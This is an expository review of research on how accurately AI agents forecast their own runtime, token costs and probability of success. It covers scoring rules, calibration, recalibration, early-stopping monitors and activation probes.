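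In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on story points, the numbers that software teams give to pieces of work to show their relative size. The models worked from the titles and descriptions of items in 16 software projects. Without examples, each model's estimates had an average rank correlation of between 0.35 and 0.41 with the developers' points. Deep learning systems that other researchers had trained on 80% of the data reached 0.31 to 0.34. Five examples from the same project raised the best model's figure to 0.45, and choosing examples from across the project's range of points helped. Two of the four models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were small and cheap, so the strongest models may well do better.

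Developers assign story points before doing the work, so the points don't measure the effort it actually took. They also have no unit, and five points might mean an afternoon in one project and a week in another. Suppose a team gives three points each to two items, and one takes 4 hours and the other 40. A model that predicts three points for both gets a perfect score, which means only that it matched the team's estimates, including any errors in them.

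Anyone who wants an agent to rank jobs may get better results by asking it to estimate each job separately than by asking it to compare them. When Shetty and colleagues asked models directly which of two items had more points, the models were right 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 59% to 74% when the ranking came from separate estimates for each item. People, by contrast, usually find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to put a number on each.

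### Forecasts of an agent's own runtime

AgentTime's forecasting experiment covers 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to computer use and research projects. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko showed each agent a task and asked how many minutes it would need. To measure its natural runtime, they had the same agent do the task in a separate session with no requested duration or time limit. The agent did not see its forecast in that session, so the forecast could not influence its pace.

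| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation factor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical ratio of forecast to runtime | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median runtime | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Log-log slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

A deviation factor of 2.6 means a typical forecast for a one-hour job is 23 minutes or a little over two and a half hours. That is far worse than the average error of 20% to 30% that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give for people. But people mostly estimate kinds of work they have done before, and these agents had no record of earlier runs.

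All three agents had the same median forecast, although Fable 5.1 typically took twice as long as Sol. Perhaps the models were forecasting how long such tasks take in general, with little adjustment for their own speed. Much of Sol's extra error is a constant bias that a company could remove. If the logarithms of its errors follow a bell curve, dividing all its forecasts by 3 would lower its deviation factor from 3.8 to about 2.6. A bell curve implies that 82% of the forecasts were too high, close to the actual 83%. Correcting for constant bias would barely help the other two agents, because most of their error varies from task to task.

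In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested older models on 68 much shorter tasks, such as writing a small program or a summary, which took them between 1 and 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated, with median ratios of 0.55 for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual times, while neither small model's had a significant correlation, even though Qwen3-8B's median ratio was closer to 1 than GPT-5's. On six further tasks that required tools, such as debugging a project with several files, forecasts were off by factors of 5 to 10.

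Garikaparthi also tested whether models could tell which of two tasks would take longer. With randomly chosen pairs, they were almost always right. He then put together 26 difficult pairs, including 11 in which the task that looked harder finished sooner. Across the 26 pairs, the models were right 46% to 58% of the time, and GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 misleading pairs right. This suggests that the models judge time by apparent difficulty. The result is weak evidence about ordinary jobs, because he chose the pairs so that judging by apparent difficulty would fail.

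The newer models in AgentTime had smaller errors, but some of the improvement may come from the longer tasks, because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found in an earlier study with Fable 5 and Sol that forecasts were closer to the actual runtime on longer tasks. Asking for minutes may inflate forecasts for short tasks, since an answer of "1" for a 20-second question is three times too high. But rounding can't be the main cause, because Garikaparthi asked for seconds and found even larger overestimates.

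More information about the task doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate either. In another preliminary study, agents forecast how long they would need to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Some saw only the task, others also had the documentation, and a third group had both and could also run the program. The extra information didn't consistently reduce the error of either Claude Opus 5 or Sol, and it led Sol to predict longer times.

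### Why earlier forecasts looked flat

The slopes of about 0.9 to 1.1 are surprising because in the first preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 had a slope of 0.24 and GPT-5.5 had a slope of 0.19. Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time.

The range of task lengths could explain part of the difference. All the tasks in the preliminary study came from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs. GPT-5.5's runs took 5 to 38 minutes, and Opus 4.8's took 10 to 177 minutes. The full AgentTime suite ranges from questions that an agent can answer in seconds to open-ended projects.

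Chance lowers the slope even for a perfect forecaster, and it does so more when the tasks differ little in length. Suppose each run takes either half or twice the task's typical time, with equal probability, and the forecaster knows every typical time exactly. If the typical times are 20 and 40 minutes, the slope is only 0.2. If they are 1 and 64 minutes, it is 0.9. In both cases the slope is

variation between tasks / (variation between tasks + variation by chance),

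with both variations measured as variances of the logarithms. Chance contributes the same amount in the two cases, but the tasks themselves differ far more in the second.

Random variation this large is probably unusual. In the coding runs that Bai and colleagues collected, the attempt that used the most tokens, out of four at the same task, used about twice as many as the attempt that used the fewest. In this example, the difference is usually fourfold. Something other than chance probably also contributed to the flat forecasts.

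An agent can also get a high slope just by recognising the type of task. Suppose it forecasts one minute for every exam question and 90 minutes for every program. Its forecasts will follow the runtimes closely across the whole suite, but they won't show which program will take longest. Mixing types of work had a large effect when AgentTime asked agents to work for a set time. Fable 5.1's slope was 0.59 across all tasks but only 0.24 between runs of the same task.

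Sol was tested both on the full suite and in a later ProgramBench study. On the ProgramBench tasks it often stopped after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of the task, so there was little variation for its forecasts to predict. Across the full suite its slope was 0.89. This fits the idea that the range of tasks affects the slope, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The study with the low slopes used older models, and it asked the agent to give its forecast on the first line of the session in which it did the work.

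Ofengenden and Andriushchenko have published their run data, so someone could test the explanation by calculating a slope for each benchmark. ProgramBench alone has 14 tasks in the suite. The result would matter to a company whose jobs are all of one kind, such as moving databases, because a slope of 0.9 across exam questions and research projects doesn't show that an agent can tell a long move from a short one.

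### Forecasts of token use

Agents billed by the token usually cost more than they forecast. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 coding problems that each required a fix to an existing project. Each model, running as an agent, could look through the code and run the existing tests, but had to finish with an estimate instead of a fix. It estimated input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, separately for each stage of the work.

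The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of output tokens. The highest for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2. All eight models forecast too few tokens, especially input tokens. Their input forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when actual use rose into the millions.

Estimates can also be expensive to produce. Forecasts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task itself. Sonnet 4.5's forecasts were better and cost 32% as much as the task. GPT-5.2's cost less than 6% as much and still reached moderate correlations. Evaluators should therefore report the cost of forecasts along with their accuracy, since a company is unlikely to pay for an estimate that costs more than the work.

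The thirtyfold difference between runs of the same task that Bai and colleagues report is an extreme case. The most expensive of four runs usually costs about twice as much as the cheapest. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, a perfect forecaster would then have a deviation factor of only about 1.3. Chance therefore usually causes a fairly small error, but the costs of a few runs will still be far from even a very good forecast.

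Human judgements of difficulty don't help much in forecasting how many tokens an agent will use. Experts had sorted the 500 problems into groups by how long a professional developer would need. The rank correlation between these groups and token use was only 0.32 (Kendall's tau). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A company that prices an agent's work by the hours an employee would need will therefore often be wrong.

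Input tokens are hard to forecast because an agent works through many separate calls to the model, and each call sends the earlier conversation again. If the conversation starts with L tokens and grows by g tokens per call, K calls use

K × L + g × K × (K − 1) / 2

input tokens. With 10,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per call, 20 calls use 580,000 tokens and 40 calls use 1.96 million. An agent that expects 20 calls and needs 40 is wrong about the calls by a factor of 2 but about the tokens by a factor of 3.4. If it also forgets that it will read everything again, it might count the conversation it expects after 20 calls just once and forecast about 50,000 tokens, roughly a fortieth of the true figure.

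Providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, so the bill rises more slowly than the number of tokens. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that this discounted text was the largest part of the cost at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs.

### Updating the forecast during the work

A forecast made before the work starts can't account for a failed test or a missing file, so Lin and colleagues designed BAGEN to collect a new forecast at every turn. They replay a finished run to the model that produced it, with a summary of what the agent had used by each turn. The model then gives a range for the remaining cost or declares the task impossible. Because this happens after the run, the tokens used for forecasting don't add to the cost being forecast.

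Lin and colleagues tested five models on a box-pushing puzzle, search-based questions, code repairs and a simulated warehouse. On successful runs, the models' estimated ranges contained the actual remaining cost between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and the task. BAGEN sets no target for this share, but a range that is usually wrong isn't much use for setting a budget.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. This held throughout the run, although overestimates became more common later. The warehouse costs included money and storage space, so the optimism was not limited to tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to balanced errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B were the most optimistic.

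Training helps, but mostly on the kind of task used in training. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, first on examples of good ranges from the puzzle, then with rewards for accurate ranges. The share of its ranges that contained the actual cost rose from 10.5% to 47%. With similar training on warehouse costs, the share reached 78.5%. When they moved trained models between the puzzle and the search questions, the models kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task.

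Ouyang and colleagues leave the language model out of the forecast altogether. Their system, TokenCast, learns from the records of earlier runs with LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It describes each stretch of a run by three numbers: how many calls it contains (n), how much it lengthens the conversation (g), and how many tokens it uses beyond those needed to read the starting conversation at every call (b). If stretch B follows stretch A, the value of b for the two together is

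b of A + b of B + (calls in B × growth in A).

The last term counts the text from A that every call in B processes again. If the agent adds 10,000 tokens while exploring the code and then makes 30 calls to repair it, the exploration adds 300,000 tokens to the repair's total. TokenCast makes one forecast this way and another by predicting the remaining total directly, and a further model combines the two.

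The researchers compared TokenCast with four other methods on four sets of tasks and six models. One method was the agent's own forecast, and the other three were adapted from methods for predicting the length of a single response. The table compares TokenCast's average error with that of the best other method in each of the 24 combinations of task set and model.

| When TokenCast makes the forecast | Forecast for | Average reduction in error | Combinations where another method did better |
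|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The whole task | −2.2% | 15 of 24 |
| Before a call | That call | 1.9% | 9 of 24 |
| During a call | That call | 30.4% | 0 of 24 |
| After completed calls | The rest of the task | 27.8% | 0 of 24 |

TokenCast has little or no advantage before the work starts, even allowing for the demanding standard of comparison. That standard is the best of four methods, chosen after seeing the results, though nobody would know in advance which one to use. On coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the average error before the work started was 144,000 tokens for TokenCast and 152,000 for the agent's own forecasts. After some calls had finished, it was 80,000 for TokenCast and 126,000 for the agent.

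The agent could see the same record of its work but made worse use of it. Three simple measures helped TokenCast most at that stage: the length of the last input, the number of plan steps remaining and the number of calls that had made no progress. Updating the forecasts after every call takes only 33 milliseconds in total for an average coding run.

However, TokenCast needs records of similar work. On a new kind of task, its errors after completed calls were 47% larger than those of the agent's own forecasts. With 20 tasks of that kind to learn from, they were 15% smaller. A company that gives an agent an unfamiliar job should probably start with the agent's own forecast and switch to a learned one after a few dozen similar jobs.

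### Why agents overestimate minutes but underestimate tokens

An agent can overestimate how long a job will take while underestimating how many tokens it will use. This can happen when it expects too few calls but overestimates the time per call by a larger factor. Suppose it forecasts 20 calls of 45 seconds each, or 15 minutes, but needs 40 calls of 9 seconds each, or 6 minutes. If the conversation grows as in the earlier example, it forecasts 580,000 input tokens and uses 1.96 million.

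The contradiction may also come from comparing different studies. None of them asked the same agent to estimate both minutes and tokens before a run. Bai and colleagues used older models and only coding problems, nearly all of them expensive. AgentTime used newer models, and 52 of its 222 tasks were exam questions. If models overestimate small jobs and underestimate large ones, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the tickets, the choice of tasks alone could produce opposite errors. This explanation is less likely for the newest models in AgentTime, because their slopes were close to 1.

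Researchers have proposed several other causes, but have tested few of them directly.

| Proposed cause | Error it would explain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models rely on how long work takes people | Too many minutes | Partly tested: models give lower figures for themselves than for people, but perhaps not low enough |
| Models don't know their own speed | Too many minutes | Only indirect tests |
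| Models overlook how often they read the same text again | Too few tokens | Not tested directly, and cannot explain all of it |
| Models copy the figures in a worked example | Too few tokens | Tested and rejected |
| Models are too optimistic about the work that remains | Too few tokens and other costs | The pattern is consistent, but its cause is unknown |

**Human timescales.** Garikaparthi suggests that models have learned how long tasks take people and give answers on that scale. They don't just repeat the human figure, since models in the preliminary AgentTime study gave much lower figures for themselves. For rebuilding the program LuaJIT, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person, about two years of full-time work. But on short tasks the models forecast no advantage over people. If models start from a human figure and reduce it too little, their forecasts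 should be most inflated on short tasks, which is what the earlier study of Fable 5 and Sol found.

Garikaparthi points out that a model can't observe how fast it is running. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. Researchers could test the effect of this directly by telling some agents their measured speed and comparing their forecasts with those of agents that don't know it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave that to future work, but they did ask agents, after a run finished, how long it had taken. Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the timestamps in the record. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues about time, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4 and the other two agents by about 2.6.

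Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from exam questions. On the 13 longer tasks, the deviation factors without clues were between 1.4 and 2.0, so a record of the work shows roughly how long it took even without a clock. For longer jobs, not knowing which steps will be needed may therefore be a bigger problem than not knowing the speed, but 13 tasks are too few to be sure.

AI agents underestimate how many tokens they will use, and overlooking how often they reread the same text is at most part of the cause. Bai and colleagues found the largest underestimates for input tokens, which is consistent with overlooked rereading. But the agents also underestimated output tokens, which rereading does not affect. In BAGEN, which counts only newly generated tokens, models still underestimated how many they would need.

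Bai and colleagues showed the models a worked example with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have pulled the models' forecasts towards that figure. They repeated the test without the example for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the only models that still followed the instructions reliably without it. The underestimates became worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

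A company can investigate the remaining explanations with its own agent at little cost. Before each job, it could ask the agent in a separate session to estimate the number of calls, the time per call, the tokens it will write and the total tokens, then compare each estimate with the log after the job. If the agent is right about the number of calls but expects each to take five times too long, telling it its measured speed may be enough. If it expects half as many calls as it needs, records of similar jobs are more likely to help.

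## Forecasting whether an attempt will succeed

An estimate of 30 hours is no use if the agent can't do the job, so the company should also ask for a feasibility forecast. The forecast has to name the agent, the test and the budget. For the reports job, the question might be: "What is the probability that this version of the agent, in one attempt and with at most $5,000 of tokens, moves all 200 reports so that their totals match for the past 12 months?" An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, even if another $100 would have been enough to finish.

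A forecast of whether an AI system will succeed at a task should specify the system's settings and the number of attempts, because both can change the outcome. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that a task's difficulty depends on who attempts it, and that several attempts can make a hard task much easier. In their tests on mathematics questions, OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B answered 86.6% correctly on its lowest reasoning setting and 92.0% on its highest.

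### Repeated attempts

The same agent can fail a task and later pass it. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A forecast should therefore estimate the success rate, the share of attempts that would pass if the agent started the same task from scratch many times.

At 95% confidence, a single failure rules out only success rates above 95%. Five failures in a row rule out rates above about 45%, and thirty rule out rates above about 10%. No number of failures can rule out every rate above zero, so in practice "infeasible" has to mean that the success rate is too low to justify paying for an attempt.

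Evaluators often report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed, called pass^k. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For an agent that passed 2 of 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, and pass^5 is zero.

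In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had 12 set-ups each attempt 500 coding tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved 88% at least once and under 1% every time. Its chance of success must therefore have varied greatly between tasks, as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks, so retrying helps much less than the average success rate suggests.

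Even the average is uncertain after one run of each task. In the same experiments, the share of the 500 tasks solved varied between identical runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The calculations in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) imply that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

### Scores for probabilities

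The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. Suppose an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks but always forecasts 73%. Its score is

0.35 × (0.73 − 1)² + 0.65 × (0.73 − 0)² = 0.372.

If it always forecasts 35%, its score is

0.35 × (0.35 − 1)² + 0.65 × (0.35 − 0)² = 0.2275.

If the success rate is r and the forecast is always p, the expected Brier score is r(1 − r) + (p − r)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals r, which is why the score rewards honest probabilities.

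The log score, which is −ln(p) after a success and −ln(1 − p) after a failure, has the same property. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certainty. If an agent forecasts 99% and fails, it loses 0.98 points on the Brier score and 4.6 on the log score. If it forecasts 100% and fails, its log score is infinite, however good its other forecasts were. Agents do forecast 100%, so an evaluator who uses the log score should announce a limit on forecasts in advance, such as 99%.

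Always forecasting 35% gives a much better score than always forecasting 73%, but neither forecaster can tell one task from another. The usual measure of that ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses it to test whether agents can tell feasible tasks from blocked ones. Applied to successes and failures, the formula is

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ × P(p⁺ = p⁻),

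where p⁺ is the forecast for a randomly chosen success and p⁻ the forecast for a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 if every success had a higher forecast than every failure, and 0.5 if the forecasts are no better than guesses.

Suppose half the tasks are easier, with a 60% chance of success, and half are harder, with a 10% chance. The overall success rate is still 35%.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
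|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | 0.372 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Always 35% | 0.2275 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 60% for easier tasks, 10% for harder ones | 0.165 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 95% for easier tasks, 80% for harder ones | 0.471 | 1.35 | 0.77 |

The third forecaster knows the exact chances but has an AUROC of only 0.77, because some easier tasks fail and some harder ones succeed. The fourth has the same AUROC but the worst Brier and log scores in the table. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, 2026) criticises evaluations of agents for confusing good ranking with accurate probabilities, which ranking measures like AUROC don't test.

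A calibration curve shows the errors that AUROC doesn't measure. The evaluator groups the forecasts into ranges, such as 70% to 80% and 80% to 90%, and plots each group's success rate against its average forecast. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size. It is 0.38 for the agent that always forecasts 73% and zero for the one that always forecasts 35%. The curve requires many attempts in each group. If 4 of 10 attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the group's success rate runs from 12% to 74%.

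### Forecasts before, during and after a run

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35 of 100 tasks and gave its finished work an average 73% chance of success. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of code repairs that change an average of 107 lines across four files. Each forecast came from a second agent, built on the same model, that could read the code but not run or change it.

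| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Brier score of these forecasts | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score of always forecasting the share solved | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| AUROC of the forecasts before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Average forecast at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | 67%, 63%, 47% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 58%, 37%, 17% |
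| Average forecast for the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

All three models were overconfident before the run, and a company that knew only their past success rates could have made better forecasts. The models were weak at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, but 100 tasks are too few to measure this well. The 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecasts could have been anywhere from nearly useless to fairly good at making this distinction.

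The models became less confident as the runs went on, but this didn't help identify failures. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2 Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's, yet the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during its runs, which might be a real improvement, but Gemini solved only 22 tasks.

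Seeing the finished work didn't help either. All three models had a lower AUROC after seeing it than before the run, although the differences were small enough to be chance. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the forecaster initially gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting. After seeing the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed.

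Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before giving a probability. This lowered the average forecasts to 61% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude, at about twice the cost. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its forecasts by about as much for correct repairs as for faulty ones, so it became no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for faulty repairs, but again the difference could be due to chance.

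### Contracts that charge for failure

Overconfidence matters most when failure is expensive. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on models' forecasts, including one in which they offered the models paid work.

In the first experiment, GPT, Claude and Llama models predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. All overestimated their success rates, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, though newer Claude models tended to be.

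In the contracts experiment, a model was offered nine Python tasks in a row. For each one, it estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. It could see its earlier contracts and results, but not whether it would have succeeded on those it declined.

The researchers built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine contracts, so exactly half of the offers were solvable. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would make no profit on average, while a model with perfect knowledge of its abilities would make 50 cents per offer.

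A model that wants the highest average profit should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. More generally, it should accept if

chance of success > loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure).

The models' decisions were sensible given the probabilities they stated. With few exceptions, they accepted contracts when their stated probability of success was above some threshold and declined the rest. All of them were somewhat averse to risk, so their thresholds were higher than the one that would maximise profit. But they overestimated their chances of success, so they still accepted too many contracts that they would fail.

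The fourth forecaster in the earlier table loses money this way. It estimates a 95% chance of success for tasks that have a 60% chance, and 80% for tasks that have a 10% chance. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts every offer and loses an average of 30 cents per offer. With a threshold of 90%, it would accept only the easier tasks and earn an average of 10 cents per offer, even though its forecasts would be just as wrong.

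Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC had not improved and its forecasts were only somewhat lower, so most of the gain came from being more selective. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed close to zero. After nine contracts, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half of the time.

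The researchers instructed the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, which may explain part of the selectivity. They also turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. Ordinary work includes many borderline tasks, which are probably harder to judge than tasks that every model solves or every model fails.

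In the third experiment, the models worked on 499 longer coding tasks and made a new forecast after each of up to 70 actions. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 had become less confident. Perhaps this is because the agent doing the work also made the forecasts here, while Kaddour and colleagues used a second agent. The two newest models in the experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old, so current models may do better.

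### Stopping runs that will fail

A forecast made during the run can still save money if it predicts failure early enough. In the BAGEN tests by Lin and colleagues, models usually rated a task impossible too late for that. In runs that eventually failed, models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

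Stopping each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved very different amounts with different models.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms, as a share of turns in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
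| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The savings were largest on the warehouse simulation and code repairs. They were close to zero on search questions, where runs were short and three of the five models never correctly declared a task impossible.

In exchange, the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. False alarms do more harm than the last column suggests, because one is enough to end a run. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives the example of two checks that each let through 98% of the runs that would have succeeded. If both checks stop the same runs, 98% continue, but if they stop different ones, only 96% do. An agent that checks itself at every turn could lose many more.

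Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose a company makes 100 attempts at $10 each and half of them fail. Stopping early saves half the cost of the failures, or $250, but loses three successes. The company is worse off if each success is worth more than about $83, unless it spends the $250 on more attempts. That would pay for 25 attempts, and the company would come out ahead if more than three succeeded.

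### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A high AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster can tell when a run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two repairs to Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each repair ten times, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A forecaster that gives every attempt at the first a 90% chance and every attempt at the second a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. For either repair alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same forecast.

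Published AUROCs mostly measure the first ability. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.9% of the success-failure pairs came from different tasks or different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors given the first few steps had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55. AUROCs were higher later in the run and for weaker models. Across 17 models, failures were harder to predict for more capable models.

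The timing of the forecasts can also inflate the results. A checkpoint at 25% of a run depends on the final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at such checkpoints but 0.57 at a fixed turn, when it had seen a similar amount of work. Kaddour and colleagues also timed their mid-run forecasts by percentage of the run, so a company couldn't collect forecasts the same way while an agent is working.

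Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the practical effect of this difference by replaying recorded runs with a limit of 2 million tokens. Attempting tasks in turn solved 53 of them, while starting with the tasks that another model had solved most often relative to their token use solved about 167. This comparison used each task's average token use, which a company wouldn't know before its first attempts. On a second model's runs, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising attempts didn't increase the number of tasks solved. The monitor would have needed an AUROC within tasks of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to do so.

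The savings Lin and colleagues report from early stopping don't contradict this, because they are relative to letting every run finish, not to choosing better tasks. Their alarms may also partly reflect task difficulty.

A company wants to know how difficult a task is before the job starts, and an outside predictor may judge this better than the agent does. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes a system that learns from records of which agents solved which tasks and from features of the agents and tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that it reached an AUROC of 0.84 on new coding tasks without any attempt at them, and 0.79 from the problem description alone. Both scores are well above the 0.53 to 0.64 of the models' own forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' study, although the tasks were different.

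### What recalibration can repair

If an agent's probabilities are too high in a consistent way, a company can correct them using past outcomes. A common method is Platt scaling, which replaces each forecast p with

1 / (1 + exp(−a − b × ln(p / (1 − p)))).

The analyst chooses a and b to fit past results. For the forecaster that gives 95% and 80%, setting a to about −4.5 and b to about 1.67 corrects the forecasts to 60% and 10%. Its Brier score improves from 0.471 to 0.165, and it would now decline the harder contracts.

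Recalibration keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as b is positive, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts for its finished work, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Asking the model to look for bugs had reduced the error only to 0.30. But the AUROC of those forecasts was 0.58, so the corrected probabilities must mostly be close to 35%. They would help a company predict how many of 100 repairs will work, but not which ones. Recalibration can do even less for a model that gives nearly every task a 99% chance, as Gemini 3 Pro did, because tasks with the same forecast get the same correction.

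The correction also requires enough relevant outcomes. With 30 past attempts and a success rate of 35%, the rate is uncertain by about 17 percentage points in either direction. A new version of the agent or a different kind of work may need a new correction. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) notes that earlier work on using models' internal activity to choose between them had not checked whether success estimates stay valid when the questions are in a different language.

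Distinguishing tasks likely to succeed from those likely to fail requires better information, and one easy way to look for it is to ask the model different questions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task and found that a model's ratings of the effort required and its own ability predicted correct answers better than its stated confidence did. A company could collect these ratings along with the model's estimated probability of success, and use past outcomes to decide how much weight to give each.

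Training can also improve these forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks. At every step the model gave its chance of eventual success, and part of its reward was 1 − (forecast − outcome)². The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC in the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the exact reward, compared with a rise of 0.02 for a model trained only to give its answers in the right format. The model had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was still poor at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

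Lin and colleagues seemed to have more success with the same small model, raising the accuracy of its feasibility judgements on the puzzle game from 25.5% to about 90% by training it on examples. But accuracy can be misleading when most attempts fail. Another model in the study solved only 7% of the puzzles, so it would have been right 93% of the time if it had declared every puzzle impossible. Some models trained with rewards alone did learn to answer "impossible" every time.

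### Prediction from internal activity

Researchers have also tried to predict success from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a task, instead of asking the model. They use a probe, a small statistical model that learns from activations and past results to predict whether the language model will succeed.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before the model began its answer. On mathematics questions, most of the probes had AUROCs above 0.7, and they usually did better than predictions from the length or wording of the question. The researchers also used the probes to choose which of several models should answer each question. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at 70% lower cost.

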